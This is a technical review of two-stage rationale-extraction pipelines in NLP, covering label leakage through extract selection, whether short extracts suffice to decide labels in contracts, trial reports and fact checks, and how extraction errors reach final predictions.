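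The same can happen with trial reports. The fact that group B took liraglutide might appear in the methods section, while the results section has a separate sentence for each group. An extractor that reads the whole report could always select the sentence about the liraglutide group. The classifier would learn that the sentence it receives is about the drug in the query, and answer correctly. A doctor who saw only that the ratio "fell in group B" couldn't check the answer without knowing that group B took liraglutide.

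The definition is strict, and even an extractor that works as intended can violate it. If an extractor always selects the clearest statement of a result, a vague sentence in the rationale implies that the report had nothing clearer. This information comes from the choice of sentence, though it would hardly mislead anyone. In practice, the main concern is how much of the label comes from the choice.

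### Tests for leakage

Jethani and colleagues proposed a test called EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on random selections. Each unit has a 50% chance of being kept, independently of the text. Random selections can't encode the label, so the evaluator has to learn what the selected content itself implies. The evaluator then labels the extractor's rationales. If it does much worse than the system's own classifier, that classifier was probably using the choice of text to predict the label.

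On MNIST, L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4% under EVAL-X, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognize an enlarged heart and about half of the images showed one, its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

A low score can also result from a rationale's length. A random half of a 728-word movie review will almost always contain more than 300 words, whereas a rationale may contain ten. The evaluator was trained on almost no extracts that short, so it may misjudge short text rationales even if they contain good evidence. The criticism of L2X still holds, because nobody could identify a digit from one pixel.

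A good score isn't conclusive either, as a small example from Puli and colleagues shows. The input is three fair coin flips, a, b and c. The label matches a with probability 0.9 if c = 1, and matches b with probability 0.9 if c = 0. An extractor that selects a when c = 1 and b when c = 0 uses c without showing it. Someone who knows only the value of a would predict the label correctly 70% of the time (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.5). The extractor's choice raises this to 90%, because it selects a only when the label is likely to match it.

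EVAL-X can use the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the true label, where higher is better. Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for encoding and call the result STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E_v ; y | x_v = a)

The last term, averaged over the rationales, is the mutual information between the choice and the label once the selected values are known. It is zero if the rationale doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues set α to 20 in their experiments. The probabilities in the coin example give these scores, in natural logarithms:

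| What the extractor selects | EVAL-X | Mutual information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, plus a or b as c dictates | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only a or b, as c dictates | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X gives the best score to the extractor that shows everything relevant. But when extractors may select only one item, EVAL-X scores the extractor that hides c above both honest ones, while STRIPE-X ranks it last. Pipelines nearly always limit the length of the rationale, which is the condition under which EVAL-X fails.

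Tests that delete the rationale do worse still. When c = 1, the label depends only on a, so b and c carry no information about it once a is deleted. The extractor that leaves out c therefore gets a perfect score. Puli and colleagues list FRESH among the evaluations with this flaw, but they use that name for a deletion test, not for the pipeline that Jain and colleagues built.

STRIPE-X is hard to apply to ordinary documents because it requires an estimate of how often the extractor makes each selection given the same words, and in real text the same words rarely appear in the same positions twice. Puli and colleagues' test on language used much simpler text, film reviews built from a template. Each review had two adjectives, one for the reviewer's day and one for the film, followed by a sentence that either left them as they were or told the reader to swap them. Puli and colleagues asked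 Llama 3, a language model, for the sentiment and all the words it had relied on. On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Llama 3's STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 of a coin flip.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that an extractor that decides on a label before selecting text can easily pass EVAL-X. Their extractor takes the label that a full-text model predicts for a movie review, then selects the review's words that are most typical of that label, based on how often each word occurs with each label in the training data. The selection does not depend on why the full-text model predicted that label.

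The full-text model was 92.5% accurate, and Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10 points under EVAL-X as a sign of encoding. The evaluator's accuracy was 61.5% with one selected word and 77.6% with five, so the test flagged the extractor in both cases. With ten words, accuracy rose to 83.7%, a small enough drop to pass, and with 100 words it matched the full-text model almost exactly. A long review usually contains enough praise and complaint to support either verdict, so an extractor can select words to fit a decision, and an evaluator that relies on their ordinary meaning can't detect this.

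### Whether separate training prevents leakage

Codes develop because the extractor and the classifier adapt to each other, so training them separately should help. The BERT-to-BERT pipeline in *ERASER* protects well against private codes because its classifier trains only on human rationales. If the extractor selected commas for one label and full stops for another, the classifier could not have learned what they meant. The extractor's training also doesn't reward it for signaling the label.

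Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to provide similar protection without human rationales. Its classifier trains on random selections, like the EVAL-X evaluator, and the extractor learns to select whatever lets this classifier predict well. On MNIST, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and EVAL-X was 86.7% accurate when predicting from REAL-X's selections. On artificial data where one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the joint systems did so between 24% and 62% of the time.

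But this held only while REAL-X could select enough features. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature in a similar artificial task, on at least 80% of the inputs it behaved like the extractor that hides c. In an image task with four patches to choose from, it did so on every image. Training the classifier separately prevents it from learning a code, but the extractor can still use hidden information to choose what the classifier receives.

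Human rationales bring a different risk, because the annotators knew the label when they marked the text. The doctors who marked trial reports had answered the query themselves, and the annotator of the movie reviews highlighted phrases that justified the rating. In the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving", an annotator justifying a positive rating would mark "superb and moving" and leave out "drags", while one justifying a negative rating would do the reverse.

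An extractor can't reproduce such markings without first predicting the rating, so training on them teaches it to predict a rating and then select text that fits, even though it never exchanges an error signal with the classifier. The classifier has trained almost entirely on one-sided extracts, so it has learned to predict "positive" with high confidence whenever it receives praise. The film review that mentions Iran is an example, since its extractor also learned from human rationales.

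The choice of text is less likely to give away the label in trial reports, because for any one query a report rarely contains strong evidence for two different labels. A doctor who knows the answer will therefore mark much the same sentence as one who is still looking for it. Scoring each sentence separately, as the extractor in *Evidence Inference 2.0* does, reduces the risk further.

FRESH is more exposed because its classifier trains on extracts that depend on a support model trained on the labels, so the classifier can learn any code the selections happen to contain. But FRESH has no feedback to turn an accidental pattern into a reliable code. An extractor that favours hyphens in negative reviews isn't rewarded for this, so it won't start selecting them more often. This is consistent with the probe results, in which FRESH's masks usually revealed a little about the decision.

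Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an extract can be a true summary, free of hidden decisions, only if the extractor has no access to the final task. They knew of no model that met this condition. The sentence extractor for trial reports comes fairly close to meeting it, because it trains without the labels, though the people who marked its evidence had the labels.

Separate training does not prevent a dominant selector, because the selector can determine the label without the classifier being trained alongside it. A classifier trained on human rationales would respond to Hsia and colleagues' typical words just as a jointly trained one would. The Iran example suggests a test for any pipeline. The tester changes a word outside the rationale that shouldn't matter, such as the country, and sees whether the extractor selects different text and the label changes with it. This can reveal a hidden reason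 for the label, but only if the tester thinks of the right word to change.

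## The assumption that a short extract is enough to decide

A two-stage pipeline assumes that a small part of the text is enough to determine the label. Whether that is true depends on the document and the task, so the assumption can be false even if both models work perfectly. If the extract leaves out something that matters, the pipeline can give the wrong label even with no leakage.

### The assumption and its companions

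For a text x, a query q and a label y, the assumption is that some short rationale r satisfies

P(y | r, q) = P(y | x, q)

The left side is the probability of the label given only the extract and the query, and the right side is its probability given the whole text. Without the word "short", the assumption would always be true, because r could be the whole text. The assumption is also only that such an extract exists, not that the extractor will find it.

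Accuracy requires slightly less than this, because the predicted label stays the same as long as the extract and the full document have the same most likely label. But any doubt the extract leaves about the label limits accuracy. The highest accuracy possible from extracts alone is the average of P(y | r, q) for the most likely y. Suppose a contract clause forbids sharing information with anyone, but in 20% of contracts with this clause (an invented figure) a later paragraph makes an exception for employees. A classifier that receives only the clause can do no better than answer that employees may not see the information, which is right 80% of the time, and a larger model or more training data would not raise that figure.

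Most pipelines also assume that the extract makes sense out of context, that the extractor can judge sentences one at a time, and that annotators marked everything the classifier needs. These are separate assumptions. A clause and the definition of a term in it may together be enough to decide a query, even if the clause makes no sense alone. An extractor that scores each sentence separately may miss the definition, because nothing in the definition refers to the query. An annotator who has just read the definition may not think to mark it.

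### Where a short extract is enough

The liraglutide query fits the assumption well. The proinsulin sentence states the result for both drugs, and little else in the report could change the label, partly because the task is to identify what the report found, not to judge whether the finding is right. To judge whether the trial was well run, the doctor would need the number of patients who dropped out, the method of random assignment and much else.

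A short extract is also enough to decide many fact checks. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, describe the human rationales in FEVER as single continuous passages. The BERT-to-BERT pipeline did about as well on FEVER as a model with the full text. But this version of FEVER includes only claims that the article supports or refutes, so there is always a passage to find.

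Contracts are a harder test. Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, paired each of 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 statements, which serve as queries. A system must decide whether the contract entails the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Annotators had to mark evidence that a reader could understand without the rest of the contract, so they sometimes marked an opening paragraph as well as the clause it introduces.

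Koreeda and Manning gave classifiers only the statement and this oracle evidence. BERT-large chose correctly between entailment and contradiction 90.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a model that reads the whole contract. With the smaller BERT-base, the figures were 91.8% and 88.3%. The marked evidence was evidently enough for these models, but the experiment left out pairs where the contract doesn't mention the statement.

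### When the meaning depends on other sentences

Single sentences often can't be fully understood out of context. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to rewrite Wikipedia sentences so that they could stand alone. About 30% were understandable without changes, over 60% needed edits such as replacing a pronoun or adding the name of an event, and about 10% could not be fixed with small edits. For example, a sentence from an article on Croatia at the football World Cup begins "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final", which doesn't identify the team or the competition.

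The sample excluded the first sentence of every page, which usually names the subject, so the share of self-contained sentences in whole articles is probably somewhat higher. But Choi and colleagues found news, literary and technical writing harder to separate from its context, so Wikipedia may be easier than trial reports. In a cancer trial report, "CR" can mean complete response or controlled release, depending on a definition several pages earlier.

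In a pipeline, the query often supplies the missing name. If the query asks about Croatia, the classifier will probably read "their" as Croatia's, even when the sentence is about another team. The article also mentions Yugoslavia, which Croatia was part of until 1991. If the extractor selected a sentence about Yugoslavia's best result, the classifier could not detect the mistake from the extract.

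Sometimes the extract and the query together aren't enough for the model. In an example from Carton and colleagues, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, but the human rationale leaves out the album's title. Without the rest of the text, the model's probability for its original prediction fell by 0.995. A person would probably have guessed that the passage and the claim were about the same album. The model had been trained on full texts, though, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar form of the input.

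Contracts often define their terms far from where they use them. Koreeda and Manning describe a clause that lets only "Representatives" see confidential information. The clause by itself supports the statement that employees may see it, but whether third parties may also see it depends on a separate definition, which might include professional advisers. Koreeda and Manning expected references to definitions elsewhere to make the task harder but found no effect. But every example with such a reference had the more common label for its query, so a model could classify them correctly without using the definition.

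The answer may require several sentences, even if each one is clear. In 28% of the contract-query pairs, the evidence was in separate places, and 81% of the contracts had at least one such pair. Koreeda and Manning's model ranks spans (sentences or list items) by how likely they are to be evidence. On the pairs with scattered evidence, a user reading down the list went through an average of 1.04 spans to find one piece of evidence but 3.84 to find all of it, although there were only 2.34 pieces on average.

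A pipeline that passed on only the top span would therefore nearly always pass on real evidence, but it would often leave out other evidence. Some of that other evidence is unnecessary, since the annotators also marked repetitions. The difficulty comes from spans that look irrelevant on their own. A list item about copying documents is easy to match to a query about copying, but the list's introductory line, "the recipient shall not", may share no words with the query.

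The reading comprehension questions in MultiRC, which require two to four sentences each, show the same dependence. Carton and colleagues removed random words from the human rationales and tracked both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency fell quickly, so the model needed most of the words. Comprehensiveness fell slowly because putting a few of these words back into the rest of the passage helped the model little. They take this pattern as a sign that the parts of the rationale work only together. But removing random words also ruins the grammar, so it isn't a clean test of whether whole sentences depend on each other.

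### Exceptions elsewhere in the text

A missing exception is usually harder to notice than a missing definition, which often makes an extract look incomplete. A clause that forbids disclosure "to any person or entity, except its employees or partners" permits disclosure to employees. If the exception is on another page and the extract omits it, the general rule looks like a complete and unambiguous answer, but that answer is wrong.

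In Koreeda and Manning's data, the exception was in the same span as the rule in 12% of pairs and somewhere else in 7%. Selecting whole sentences keeps most of the exceptions in the same span, while selecting single words may drop them. Both methods can miss exceptions elsewhere in the contract unless the extractor links them to the rule. At least one pair had such a distant exception in 44% of the contracts, which matters because a lawyer reviewing a contract needs every answer to be right.

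These exceptions also cause trouble for models that read the whole contract. Among examples with the rarer label for their query, Koreeda and Manning's model got 72% right when there was no distant exception and none right when there was one. That zero is based on about four examples at most, because only about 73 (7%) of the 1,037 pairs in the 61-contract development set had a distant exception, and only 6% of those had the rarer label.

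A classifier could compensate if it detected that something was missing, but detecting this is difficult too. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, deleted pieces of evidence and tested whether three fact-checking models could detect that the remainder was insufficient. The models succeeded 63% of the time when the deleted piece was a date but only 21% when it was an adverbial modifier, such as "temporarily". *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) adds that missing subordinate clauses were the second hardest to detect. Qualifications are often adverbial modifiers or subordinate clauses, and removing them can leave a complete sentence. "The drug lowered blood pressure" is complete even if the original continued with "unless patients also took aspirin".

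### Labels that rest on absence

Some labels depend on what a text doesn't contain. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43.2% of the pairs in the ContractNLI test set are labelled "not mentioned". Annotators marked no evidence for these pairs because there was none.

Suppose the query is whether the recipient may copy the information, and the contract doesn't mention copying. The extractor has to select something, so it passes on a sentence about where to send notices. This sentence is compatible with all three labels, since a clause elsewhere could permit or forbid copying. By itself, it barely changes the probability of "not mentioned".

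The classifier can do better only by relying on the extractor's choice. If the contract had a clause on copying, the extractor would presumably have selected it, so an irrelevant sentence suggests that no such clause exists. Under Puli and colleagues' definition, this is encoding, because the information comes from the selection rather than the selected words. A pipeline that reliably predicts "not mentioned" from irrelevant sentences, or from an empty rationale, must therefore be encoding the label. The lawyer can't verify that label from the extract either, and has to search the contract or trust the extractor.

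The label "no significant difference" in trial reports differs from the contract case because the reports usually state such results. Detecting personal attacks in online comments is closer to the contract case. In Carton and colleagues' data on Wikipedia comments, annotators highlighted the attacks, so the correct rationale for a harmless comment is empty, but confirming that a comment contains no attack requires reading all of it.

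Models that read the full text can learn to recognize when it doesn't address a query. Nayakanti and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model, identified 59% of the "not mentioned" pairs before training on the task and 89.5% after training on the correct labels alone. But not all of its overall accuracy depends on reading the contract. The 17 queries are the same for every contract, so always giving each query its most common label is right 65.9% of the time.

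Fact-checking systems often have a label for "not enough information". In a pipeline, this label can mean either that the article has no evidence on the claim or that the extractor missed evidence the article contains. The classifier's input can be identical in both cases.

Larger language models still do not reliably recognize when evidence is insufficient. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which small models often abstained or answered wrongly even when the context was sufficient, while large ones tended to answer when they should have abstained. In a recent fact-checking competition, no system scored above 0.1 on the labels for missing or conflicting evidence.

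### Mixed reviews and the test with human readers

A film review's rating depends on the balance of praise and complaint, and no single sentence has to state that balance. Suppose a review contains ten opinions of equal weight, seven of them positive, and the rating follows the majority. An extractor that picks three at random will pick mostly complaints 18% of the time. With six positive opinions, this rises to 33%, and with nine it falls to zero. A short extract is therefore usually enough to classify a one-sided review, but it is unreliable when the opinions are closely divided.

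Most of the film reviews in these experiments seem fairly one-sided. When Carton and colleagues removed random words from the human rationales for reviews, sufficiency fell slowly, the opposite of what happened with MultiRC. Many of the highlighted phrases showed the review's sentiment on their own, so the model could do without some of them.

The crowdworker study by Jain and colleagues allows a direct comparison of the two tasks, because people took the classifier's place in both. Accuracy is that of the majority answer, and confidence is on a scale from 1 to 4:

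| Source of the rationale | Film reviews: accuracy | Confidence | MultiRC: accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 99% | 3.44 | 87% | 3.50 |
| FRESH, contiguous | 92% | 3.31 | 69% | 2.78 |
| FRESH, scattered words | 87% | 3.23 | 65% | 2.60 |
| Joint model, contiguous | 88% | 3.39 | 57% | 2.90 |
| Random, contiguous | 84% | 3.18 | 65% | 2.85 |
| Random, scattered words | 65% | 2.09 | 58% | 2.56 |

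The 99% score for human rationales on film reviews is weaker evidence for the assumption than it seems, because the annotators already knew each review's rating and chose phrases to fit it, which revealed part of the answer. Praise extracted from a mixed review doesn't by itself show that the praise outweighed the complaints.

On MultiRC, the 87% for human rationales means that most questions had a short extract that was sufficient. FRESH's low score of 69% is therefore mainly a failure of extraction, not of the assumption. With only 100 texts, that score has a margin of error of about nine points, so it isn't clearly better than random spans.

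Nobody in the study read the full passages, so the study can't show whether the remaining 13% of errors with human rationales came from missing text or from hard questions. Jain and colleagues also left out trial reports because crowdworkers lack the medical knowledge, so the test doesn't cover the task where the assumption seems safest.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether the extract was enough. On MultiRC, they were slightly more confident with the joint model's contiguous rationales than with FRESH's, but their accuracy was 12 points lower. A fluent passage on the right topic may feel like evidence even when it doesn't answer the question.

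### Whether human rationales are enough for models

A rationale that lets a person decide on a label may not be enough for a classifier. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. They used three setups: training and testing on full texts, training on full texts and testing on human rationales, and training and testing on human rationales. The third setup gives the classifier the same input it would get in a pipeline with perfect extraction.

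On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa did better with rationales in at least one of these arrangements than with full texts throughout. Carton and colleagues judge the human rationales to be strong for FEVER, MultiRC and film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and the Wikipedia comments. The strong rationales are also much longer, averaging between 54 and 82 words in their three datasets, compared with between 5 and 7 in the other three.

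SST is the most surprising failure, because its rationales include every phrase with strong sentiment. Carton and colleagues derived them from existing ratings of each phrase in a sentence, so no annotator had to decide what was relevant. Perhaps the rationales leave out words like "but", which help show which of two phrases decides the sentence's overall sentiment.

An extract can't contain more information than the full text, so if a model classifies more accurately from the extract, that needs an explanation. Irrelevant passages in the full text may have distracted the model. It may also have learned from the annotators' choices of what to mark. In e-SNLI, rationales cover nearly 40% of the text for entailment but only 16% for neutral pairs, so their length alone helps to predict the label. Training on rationales also made a significant difference to accuracy on e-SNLI, which fits this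 second explanation.

Carton and colleagues also found that the sufficiency score is a poor guide to accuracy. Their version subtracts the loss of probability from 1, so a higher score is better. MultiRC and SST both scored about 0.85, but testing on rationales raised accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on SST. RoBERTa had lower sufficiency than simpler models on five of the six datasets, even though it was the most accurate.

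The score can even be high for an empty rationale. One harmless Wikipedia comment, with nothing highlighted, scored 0.971 because the model predicts "no attack" when it receives no text. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing the rationale's score S(r) with the score S(∅) for an empty input:

normalized sufficiency = (S(r) − S(∅)) / (1 − S(∅))

An empty rationale now scores 0, and one that fully preserves the prediction scores 1. After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than no text.

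*Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, from November 2025, examined whether sufficiency predicts how much a model can learn from human rationales. The study covers four models with 110 to 160 million parameters and 14 tasks drawn from six datasets, some of which have several versions. For each task, the researchers trained one model to identify the rationale words and another to classify the full text while directing its attention toward those words.

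Directing attention raised average performance on only six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. The largest gain for BERT was 14%, in recognizing arguments on topics absent from its training data. Sufficiency did not predict these gains. For BERT, the correlation across datasets was −0.49, in the expected direction, but with six datasets this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Sufficiency was also not related to how well models could identify the rationale words.

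The researchers found that, for individual texts, a larger drop in probability when the context was removed often went with a correct prediction. They conclude that the score reflects the effect of the context more than the quality of the rationale. But part of this pattern follows from the formula, which subtracts the correct label's probability given the rationale from its probability given the full text. With two labels, a difference above 0.5 means that the full-text probability is also above 0.5, so the full-text prediction must be correct. Likewise, a difference below −0.5 guarantees a wrong prediction.

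The same study's comparison of annotators is more relevant to pipelines. For hate speech, the researchers built one set of rationales from every word any annotator had marked, and another from only the words all of them had marked. The larger set preserved the predictions better in all four models. A single strict annotator may therefore leave out words that a classifier needs. However, these classifiers were all trained on full texts, so the result might differ for one trained on extracts.

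### Explanations that people write themselves

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested the assumption with explanations that people wrote in their own words. In one CoS-E example, the question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

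They trained versions of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, to predict the label from the explanation alone, from the input alone, or from both. For CoS-E, the model with only the explanation also received the answer choices, but not the question. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Input alone | Explanation alone | Both | Gain from adding the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
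| e-SNLI | 91.0 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 1.05 points |
| CoS-E, three choices | 69.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 5.58 points |
| CoS-E, five choices | 61.8 | 68.6 | 80.8 | 12.21 points |

The explanations alone were not sufficient, particularly on CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the small gap on e-SNLI to instructions that asked annotators for self-contained explanations. That gap also looks small because few errors were left to remove. Adding the input eliminated 45% of them, compared with 37% to 39% on CoS-E.

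These numbers don't apply directly to extracts. The explanations alone gave better results than the input alone on all three datasets, so people must have added information that wasn't in the input, which an extract can't do. But people tend to write explanations for a reader who has the rest of the text, and an annotator who highlights a phrase may likewise count on the reader having seen the sentence before it.

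A model also may not be able to write a good explanation, even when one exists. When another T5 model that hadn't been trained on the labels wrote the explanations from the input, the accuracy of the classifier that received only explanations fell to 89.1%, 53.5% and 45.5%. A model given only the input was more accurate in all three cases.

Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that extracts are necessarily inadequate for common-sense questions, because the reasoning isn't in the text. Nothing in the hamburger question states that people eat with friends to enjoy themselves. An extract can still satisfy the equation, since the full question doesn't state this either. A classifier that learned it elsewhere could answer just as well from "hamburger with friends" as from the whole question. The extract would be enough to determine the label, but it wouldn't show a reader why the label is right.

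## How extraction errors reach the final label

The extractor may miss a short extract even when that extract would be enough to determine the label. On full trial reports, the extractor in *Evidence Inference 2.0* picked a doctor-marked sentence for only about two thirds of the queries. Yet the pipeline's labels were right 78% of the time, averaged over the three labels, so some must have been right even though the sentence shown as the explanation was not one the doctors had marked.

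### Hits and misses

Call the extractor's selection a hit if it contains text that annotators marked for the query, and a miss if it doesn't. The pipeline's accuracy is then

P(correct) = P(hit) · P(correct | hit) + P(miss) · P(correct | miss)

This holds for any pipeline, because every query is either a hit or a miss.

Multiplying the extractor's accuracy by the classifier's can underestimate the pipeline's accuracy, as DeYoung and colleagues' results on full trial reports show. Counting each label equally, the extractor found a marked sentence for 66.4% of queries, and a classifier that always received a marked sentence was right for 84.3%. Multiplying these gives 56.0%, but the pipeline was right for 77.7%.

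The product is too low mainly because it leaves out the queries that the classifier labels correctly after a miss. With three labels, even a random guess is right a third of the time. The product also uses accuracy with oracle evidence, measured on all queries, in place of accuracy on hits. If the extractor tends to find the evidence for easy queries, accuracy on hits will be higher than accuracy with oracle evidence.

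Suppose for now that accuracy on hits does equal the oracle figure. The accuracy on misses follows from the formula:

P(correct | miss) = (0.777 − 0.664 × 0.843) / 0.336 ≈ 0.65

Out of 100 queries, the pipeline would then label 78 correctly, 56 from a marked sentence and 22 from some other sentence. It would also give 10 wrong labels from a marked sentence and 12 from some other sentence. More than a quarter of the correct labels (22 of 78) would come with a rationale that no doctor had marked for that query.

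In the 10 wrong labels with a marked sentence, the classifier misread evidence that the extractor had found. Such errors probably explain why the pipeline labels only 68% of significant decreases correctly, compared with 84% of null results, although its extractor finds the evidence about equally often for both. It mislabels 16% of decreases as increases. *Understanding Clinical Trial Reports* (Nye, DeYoung and colleagues, 2020) describes the same confusion in a related system. Given the correct evidence, that system's classifier recognized 90% of increases but only 54% of decreases. Many of the errors came from reports that described a fall in something undesirable as an improvement, as in "adverse effects were improved in the treatment group".

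### How often the classifier is right after a miss

The figure of 65% depends on the assumption about hits. The table shows what other assumptions would imply:

| Assumed accuracy on hits | Implied accuracy on misses | Implied accuracy on the missed queries with oracle evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 65% | 84% |
| 91% | 51% | 71% |
| 100% | 34% | 53% |

We can't tell from the published figures which row is right. In the last row, the classifier does no better than guessing after a miss, but it would have to be perfect on hits, which is implausible. The middle row seems quite possible, since a sentence that states its result plainly is probably easy to find and to classify.

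The last two columns differ by about 20 points in every row. Replacing the extractor with an oracle changes little on hits, because the classifier already has a marked sentence. The rise from 77.7% to 84.3% therefore has to come from the third of the queries that the extractor missed. Supplying the marked sentence raises the classifier's accuracy on those queries by about 20 points, whatever its accuracy on hits.

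Perfect extraction would remove only about 30% of this pipeline's errors. In DeYoung and colleagues' table, the pipeline scores 0.780 F1, compared with 0.843 for an oracle sentence and 0.851 for the whole marked span, a gain of 0.06 to 0.07. Their text puts the gain at about 0.08, which matches their results with SciBERT, 0.749 and 0.829. An earlier version of the paper used SciBERT, so the 0.08 is probably left over from that version.

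An extraction that misses the annotated evidence can still contain good evidence, because annotators rarely mark everything. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) measured this for the fact-checking dataset *FEVER*. They had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia, without a suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence for a sample of claims. Ordinary annotators had found only 72% of this evidence. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of his films.

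The classifier can also guess from the query. A model that received only the query was right 51.5% of the time. Lehman and colleagues suggest that this is because some types of treatment are more likely than others to have significant results. If every miss produced either a usable sentence (84.3% accuracy) or a useless one (51.5% accuracy), about 40% of misses would have to be usable to give the 65% accuracy.

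But wrong text can be worse than none, so a pipeline's accuracy can fall below that of a classifier given only the query. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, a 2026 study of biomedical claims, classifiers had an F1 score of 0.547 with the claim alone and 0.386 when they also received retrieved research text. With the correct evidence instead, they scored 0.692. Language models that output only a label gained slightly from the retrieved text, from 0.331 to 0.343, but far more from the correct evidence, which raised their F1 to 0.648.

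A reader who checks the displayed sentence can avoid some of the wrong labels, but will also reject some correct ones. Suppose a doctor rejects every label whose sentence isn't a marked one. Under the first row's assumption, she would reject 34 labels in 100, including 22 correct ones. The labels she kept would be 84% accurate, compared with 78% for all labels. In practice, she would do somewhat better, because she would also accept labels whose sentences are unmarked but clearly state the result.

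### What happens without the query

DeYoung and colleagues also trained pipelines in which neither model received the query. These are the F1 scores on full reports:

| Text given to the classifier | With the query | Without the query |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence chosen by the extractor | 0.780 | 0.510 |
| Oracle sentence | 0.843 | 0.797 |
| None | 0.511 | – |

Without the query, the pipeline does no better than a model that has the query but no report. With an oracle sentence, however, removing the query lowers performance by only 0.046. The classifier usually doesn't need the query if it has the right sentence, so most of the drop comes from the extractor.

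An extractor that doesn't see the query must choose the same sentence for every query about a report, so the classifier must give them all the same label. In the many reports whose queries have different labels, some of the answers must therefore be wrong. In a validation test, the extractor's top sentence was correct for 25.1% of queries without the query and 67.1% with it. The reports have 3.8 queries each on average, so always choosing a sentence marked for a random one of those queries would be correct about 27% of the time. The extractor had apparently learned to recognize results but couldn't identify the one the doctor wanted.

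Oracle sentences score high without a query partly because the doctors who marked them knew the query, so their selection already conveyed most of the information the query would have added. The score is also high because the result often depends little on which treatments are compared once the outcome is fixed. Nye, Marshall and colleagues (2020), in *Trialstreamer*, a system that maps the results of clinical trials, found that only 4% of outcomes in trial abstracts had different results for different pairs of treatments. Their classifier made almost no use of the treatment names.

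Extraction was a much larger obstacle a year earlier. In Lehman and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the neural pipeline scored 0.417 and the best end-to-end model 0.520, while a neural classifier given oracle evidence scored 0.739. The pipeline scored even lower than a model given only the query (0.472). Labelling the oracle evidence was fairly easy, since logistic regression on word counts reached 0.731.

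From 2019 to 2020, the score with oracle evidence rose by 0.104, while the pipeline's score rose by 0.363. Most of the pipeline's improvement came from narrowing the gap between the two scores, which fell from 0.322 to 0.063. Better language models therefore helped the pipeline mainly by finding the right sentence more often. The newer dataset is about 25% larger, but this hardly affects the comparison, because the new pipeline scored 0.763 when DeYoung and colleagues trained it on only the old data.

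### Six kinds of failure

Counting every failure as a miss hides differences in what the classifier receives and what the reader can notice:

| Failure | What the classifier receives | What it tends to do | What the reader can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed evidence | Nothing relevant to the query | Guess from the query or choose a common label | Usually that the text is irrelevant |
| Partial evidence | Some of the necessary text | Fill the gap with an assumption | An unclear reference, but rarely a missing exception |
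| Wrong query | The answer to a similar question | Report that answer | A different outcome, if the reader checks |
| Contradictory evidence | Text that supports different labels | Choose one | The conflict, if the extract includes both sides |
| Empty rationale | No text | Use a default or a fixed rule | That there is no evidence to check |
| Too much text | The evidence among irrelevant text | Find it, or respond to something else | Little, without searching the extract |

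The classifier for trial reports must output one of its three labels in all these cases, and it may do so with confidence because it trained only on marked evidence.

Partial evidence is common because trial reports often describe treatments indirectly. In abstracts that doctors annotated for Nye and colleagues, only 37% of the sentences reporting results named the treatments. Others referred to "the treatment group" or left the treatment out. A classifier can assume that this group received the intervention in the query, which is usually right. But if the query names the two treatments in the opposite order, that assumption gives the opposite of the correct label. The reader has the same information as the classifier and may make the same mistake.

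*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 scientific claims that contains similar cases. One claim is that diets low in saturated fat harm infants' development. The evidence is that children in the intervention group developed at least as well as those in the control group. This refutes the claim only because the intervention was a diet low in saturated fat, which the evidence sentence doesn't mention.

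When the extractor selects the answer to a different query, the classifier can read the sentence correctly and still produce the wrong label. The ablation without queries suggests that it mostly reports what the sentence states. If the doctor asks about liraglutide and rosiglitazone but the extractor picks a comparison of liraglutide and placebo, the classifier will probably report the placebo result. The doctor could easily overlook this mistake because the sentence names the right drug and outcome and may include a convincing P value. A sentence about recruitment would be much easier to reject.

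Contradictory evidence can come from a single study. Nye and colleagues describe a trial that gave pregnant women with chlamydia either the antibiotic erythromycin or a placebo. Overall, the rate of low birth weight did not differ significantly between the groups (8% with erythromycin and 11% with placebo, P = 0.4). At sites where the infection often persisted in the placebo group, the rate was significantly lower with erythromycin (8% versus 17%, P = 0.04). If the pipeline passes only one of these results to the classifier, the label depends on which one the extractor selects, and the reader sees no sign of disagreement. If it passes on both, the reader can see that the results differ by site, but the classifier must still output a single label, and none of its labels covers an effect that depends on the site.

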